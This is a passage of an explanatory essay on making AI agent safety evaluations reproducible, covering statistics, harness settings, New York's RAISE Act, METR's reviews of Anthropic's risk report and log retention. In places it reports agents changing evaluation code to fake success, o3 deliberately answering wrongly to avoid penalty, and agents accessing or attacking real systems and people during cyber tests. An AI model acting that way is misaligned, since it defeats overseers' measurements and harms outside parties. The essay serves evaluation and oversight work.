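- An exact replay produces the same trajectory again, token for token, so a reviewer can watch one of the 12 deletions happen.
- A repeated measurement uses new runs of the same agent on the same tasks, and should give a rate close to 4%.
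- An independent test uses another team's tasks and harness, and should lead to the same conclusion, for example that nobody should run the agent without backups.

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. Every trajectory may replay perfectly even if the 300 runs happened to give an unusually low rate. New runs may confirm a rate that is wrong because the grader makes the same mistake in all of them.

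### What a fixed seed leaves open

If an agent does harm in 20% of its runs of a task, an evaluator who runs it once with the random seed set to 7 has an 80% chance of seeing no harm. If that run is harmless, then with an open model, batch-invariant software and the same chips, anyone who repeats the test with seed 7 will get the same run. A thousand repeats would still amount to one observation, which is compatible with a harm rate of up to 95%.

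Fixing the seed can also make a lucky or unlucky benchmark score repeat. The ten scores that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for DeepSWE-preview in their simpler harness ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, with an average of 31.4%. If they had reused the seeds from the lowest-scoring run on a fully repeatable system, they would have got 28.8% every time and could not have told from those runs that the average was higher.

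Fixed seeds also make it easy to pick a favorable result. If an agent causes harm in 20% of runs, a developer who tries one seed after another will need 1.25 attempts on average to find a run without harm, and anyone who repeats the published run will get the same result. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing the seeds before the test, using a different one for each run and publishing every result. Ten seeds then give ten observations, each of which others can repeat.

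### What exact replay is good for

An evaluator can replay a run by generating the model's text again from its weights and the seed, which requires control over the software and hardware. The evaluator can instead play back the model's recorded replies, which also works for a hosted model or one that no longer exists.

Playback is useful for debugging. A developer who has fixed a crash in a harness can test the fix by feeding the harness the recorded replies from the run that crashed, instead of waiting for the same sequence to recur by chance. The test is valid only until a tool returns something different from what it returned in that run, because the remaining replies were based on the original output.

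In an incident review, replay lets reviewers rerun the agent from just before the harm with one condition changed. AISI did something similar after its July 2026 incident with Claude Mythos 5. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The original trajectory could not have shown this because it recorded the model's behavior under only one set of conditions.

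Replay can also help an auditor check that a record is genuine. If the auditor regenerates a run from the model's weights and the text matches the log, the named model almost certainly produced it and nobody edited it afterwards. When the weights aren't available, the auditor can at least grade the saved output again. This requires knowing which output each verdict refers to, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* ties every verdict to the versions of the code and the checking program, and to the environment of the run.

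### Getting the same rate from new runs

New runs will seldom give exactly the same rate as the old ones. If two teams make *n*₁ and *n*₂ independent runs, and *p* is the rate in all their runs combined, their results will differ by less than the following amount about 95% of the time when nothing has changed:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

If a second team sees 20 deletions in 300 runs, its rate is 6.7%, which is 2.7 points above the first team's 4%. The formula allows a difference of up to 3.6 points, so the two results are compatible.

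Even if the agent and the test are unchanged, the rate from a repeat of the same size will fall inside the first team's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because both rates vary by chance. Using that interval to check the new rate would therefore make about one sound result in six appear not to reproduce.

A small repeat has the opposite problem, because even a very different rate can count as agreement. If a team saw three deletions in only 30 runs, its rate would be 10%, two and a half times the original, yet the difference would still be within the 7.8 points that the formula allows. The two teams should agree beforehand on the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and conclude that their rates agree only if the whole 95% interval for the difference falls within that limit. If both true rates are about 4%, each team needs about 900 runs for an 80% chance of showing that they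 agree to within 3 points.

When a repeat gives a clearly different rate, the teams should first compare their set-ups. Epoch AI examined four public programs for running the same test of 198 science questions and found three different default temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1.0) and several different prompts. These choices made little difference on that test, where one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% across the settings. With so few questions, that spread could be due to chance.

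Choices about the agent's setup matter more. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The format of requests to the model can also matter. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface for calling the model and a widely used standard one. A second team that knew only which model and benchmark were used could easily fail to reproduce such a score.

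### Reaching the same conclusion with another test

Repeating a measurement also repeats its faults. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of scores that were wrong for reasons visible only in the logs. Some agents found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs, and others changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, caused METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. In the paper's own study of τ-bench's airline tasks, errors and ambiguities in the tasks lowered leading agents' pass^5 by nearly 50%.

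In one example, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned during a test that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should answer wrongly on purpose. The grader would record such answers as ordinary failures, so a second team that repeated the test could get the same misleading score.

Another team's tasks and harness are unlikely to have exactly the same faults. They will also give a different rate, because a rate is specific to an agent and a mix of tasks, but the conclusion should carry over. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. Two teams comparing conclusions have to agree on the first two. If one counts every change outside the assigned folder as harm and the other counts only irreversible changes, they can reach opposite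 conclusions about the same agent without either being mistaken.

Pan and colleagues also argue that evidence holds only for the exact configuration tested, and that any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow requires new tests of the affected parts. This rule is sound for a company about to use an agent, but it would be too narrow for judging a dangerous ability, because someone misusing the model won't keep to the evaluator's configuration. One verified success in any harness shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails in one harness might still succeed in a better one.

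The best harness depends on the claim being tested. According to Epoch AI, a standardized harness is usually enough to compare models, but finding out what the best models can do requires running them in leading products such as Claude Code. Adapting the harness to each model makes comparisons harder and can turn into tuning for the test. A second team checking a claim that a model can't do something should accept these drawbacks and build the strongest agent it can.

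### The replication rule that New York dropped

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of very large AI models, nearly required them to keep repeatable records of their safety tests. The bill as introduced in the New York State Legislature would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards.

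The clause had gaps. It applied only "as and when reasonably possible", it required developers to keep the records but not to publish them, and it set no minimum number of runs. It also gave outsiders no right to use the model. Without that access, they could only regrade the recorded runs or play them back, even if the records were perfect. But the bill separately required an annual outside audit, and the auditor would have had access to unredacted material.

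The final version of New York's RAISE Act drops the original law's requirements for a third-party audit and a detailed description of testing procedures. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the audit requirement was removed. The testing procedures were part of a required safety protocol. Developers must now publish a "frontier AI framework" instead, a term New York took from California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

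The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish, in a system card or elsewhere, summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The Act's provisions on testing and transparency don't require repeated runs, error bars or enough detail to replicate a test, though regulators may be able to add detail under the Act's section on rulemaking.

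A developer could therefore run a dangerous task once, see the model fail, and summarize the result as the law requires, although one failure is weak evidence that the model can't do the task. The Act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might apply to presenting that one failure as proof of safety. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a developer could point out that many published evaluations rest on single runs.

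Developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish. If they do, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This preserves the document, but not necessarily the trajectories and verdicts it is based on.

Pan and colleagues describe TEVV-Athlon, draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In its four stages, evaluators set objectives, design tests for the context of use, apply the measurements and question the resulting evidence. The last stage is a natural place to ask whether new runs would give the same answer.

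### What outsiders can check in practice

Readers can check some published results much more easily than others. AISI's report on its Zero Energy range gave the number of successes and runs for each model and noted the run that ended early, so anyone can calculate a confidence interval for each model's success rate. Souly and colleagues reported sabotage rates without giving the number of runs used to calculate them.

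Missing tasks are another common problem. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If an agent solves 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could range from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would solve. That range is wider than many of the gaps between competing models. Readers can calculate this range because OpenAI disclosed how many tasks it ran.

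Outside evaluators often contribute to system cards, but they may not have repeated the developer's tests. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR concluded that the tasks could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. More runs would not have fixed this, because METR needed harder tasks.

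METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and its visible reasoning for ten business days. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text for the system card. METR disclosed all this, so readers can see that the assessment depends largely on the developer's own measurements.

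### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much outsiders can do without repeating any runs. In its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, the *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. It bases this conclusion on eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.

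In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

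Jurkovic and colleagues did a relatively lightweight review, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They therefore checked whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but not whether new runs would produce the same evidence. Repeating the runs also can't remove their doubt about the methods, because a test that misses misalignment will keep missing it.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. This makes the published criticism more credible, though the veto right still made the review less independent.

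METR had much more access for two further documents, published in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models that existed on July 15. But it questioned a more specific conclusion of Anthropic's, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

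Greater access also made the evidence harder to publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. But METR wrote that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and readers who can't see it have to rely on METR's judgment.

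If a second trusted team reviewed the same confidential evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions and reached the same ones, readers would have more reason to believe those conclusions.

### Obstacles and possible remedies

#### Models that change or disappear

Once a company shuts down a hosted model, nobody outside the company can run it. Developers can solve this by keeping a snapshot of every model that a safety claim depends on and giving approved evaluators access. The snapshot should include the serving software and any instructions that the service adds. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider each supply part of what an agent sees, so reconstructing its exact input can be difficult even with the right weights.

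#### Secret test sets

Evaluators keep tasks secret so that developers can't train on them and agents can't look up the answers, but this also prevents other teams from repeating the test. Running the test can also expose the tasks. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own service, which is the natural reference for how a model should perform, often gives weaker guarantees of data security than other companies' services. Someone with a private benchmark may therefore have to choose between the most faithful version of the model and the safest place to send the tasks.

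A partial remedy is to divide the tasks at random into a public and a private half. Anyone can repeat the public half, and a much higher score on it than on the private half suggests that the model has seen the public tasks before. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private tasks, which is a short code calculated from the files. If anyone alters the files, the code calculated from them changes, so a trusted reviewer who later receives them can confirm that they are the ones used in the original test.

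#### Hazardous details

The log of a successful cyberattack may contain a working method of attack, so evaluators can't simply publish it. They can still publish the number of runs, the settings, the budget and the verdicts, which are enough to calculate the uncertainty. Reviewers with clearance can check the logs. The developer shouldn't choose which logs the reviewers read, because a selected few may not resemble the others. Reviewers should draw a random sample and also read the log of every run that the grader marked as a success.

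#### Cost

Evaluators commonly average 8 to 32 runs on a test like the 198 science questions, but Epoch AI did only four per provider to save money. Repeating a long agent test in full costs much more, so a second team may be able to afford only a sample. If the team repeated 100 randomly chosen runs from the test with 12 deletions in 300 runs, it would probably notice a true deletion rate of 15%, but not one of 6%. Such a sample is a useful check against gross errors or dishonesty, but it adds little precision.

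Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading existing logs provides information that scores can't, and costs far less than running more evaluations. Logs are good for finding faulty tasks and cheating. Reading them doesn't narrow the confidence interval around a rate, because it adds no new runs.

#### Live internet access

If someone posts the solution to a hacking challenge online, later agents can find it, and the success rate rises. Agents with internet access can also act against real people and organizations, as they did in AISI's July incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard for AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Repeating an earlier test under the new rules would be safer, but it would measure an agent's behavior in different conditions.

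Evaluators can replace the live internet with saved copies of the pages that agents are likely to need. Every run then uses the same pages and can't affect outsiders. But an agent may request a page that nobody saved, so evaluators should record such requests and report how many runs they affected.

### Logs worth keeping

A complete log covers what the agent received, what it did and how the grader judged it. In the scheme Kirgis and colleagues propose, the inputs include the task, the tools, the stopping conditions and every instruction from the harness or the model's provider. The record of the run includes the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results and any errors. The reasoning is especially valuable in a safety evaluation because it may show an intention before the agent acts on it. The log also includes the grader's input, scoring rules and decision.

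How to search the logs depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. Such cases are rare, so people can easily check each flagged case and discard the false alarms. Missing a real case is the greater danger, so the evaluator should design the search to flag too much.

A search of evaluation transcripts can easily miss some, as happened when Anthropic investigated its own cyber evaluations. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and in July 2026 it disclosed three incidents of unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed a missed set of transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident that dated from January.

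Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, it would probably never have found the January incident. It found the missing transcripts only because an outside reviewer was due to receive them, which is another reason to have such reviews.

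Five years, the period in New York's original bill, would be a reasonable minimum time to keep logs that support a safety claim. The logs can contain passwords, personal data and dangerous methods, so storing them for that long also requires strict limits on who can read them.

### What to record and how to state a result

Another team needs the following information to repeat a test or to work out why its own result is different:

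| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Versions | The model's dated name or snapshot, the harness, the tasks, the grader and any model that plays a user |
| Settings | Prompts, temperature, reasoning effort, seeds, tools, safeguards and internet access |
| Resources | Processors, memory, chips if known, and the limits on time, steps and tokens |
| Runs | The number of runs of each task, how the evaluator chose it, and the dates |
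| Exclusions | Every task or run left out or replaced, with the reason |
| Verdicts | The result of every run, including corrections by people |
| Logs | Where the full trajectories are, who can read them and until when |

The evaluator should set the rules for excluding runs before seeing any results. Replacing a run because its container never started is harmless, but replacing one that crashed halfway may not be. If the agent caused the crash by filling up the disk, for example, replacing the run hides a failure.

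A statement of results can fit most of this into two paragraphs. The following example is invented:

> Over ten days in November 2026, the team ran agent A 20 times on each of 50 maintenance tasks, for 1,000 runs in total. All runs used the model snapshot of October 1, harness version 2.3, temperature 1.0, four processor cores, 8 GB of memory and a limit of 100 steps, without internet access. The team replaced 12 other runs whose containers failed to start, before the model had replied. A run counted as harmful if the agent irreversibly changed anything outside its assigned folder. A program compared all files with their starting state, and two people confirmed each case it flagged. Fifteen runs were harmful, or 1.5% (95% interval for these 50 tasks: 0.9% to 2.1%). All 15 were on three tasks, which had 9, 4 and 2 harmful runs out of 20 each. The other 47 tasks had none, which leaves an upper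 bound of 14% on the harm rate of any one of them. If the tasks are a random sample of such work, the agent would do harm at least once in 20 runs on between 1.3% and 16.5% of similar tasks. All verdicts are public, and approved reviewers can read the logs until 2031.

Someone who wants to use the agent for one of the three tasks where it caused harm can see that the 1.5% average doesn't apply, since the agent went wrong in 45% of its runs on the worst of them. A second team that repeats all 1,000 runs under the same conditions should get a rate between about 0.6% and 2.4%. If it gets 4%, it can check each item in the record for what changed.
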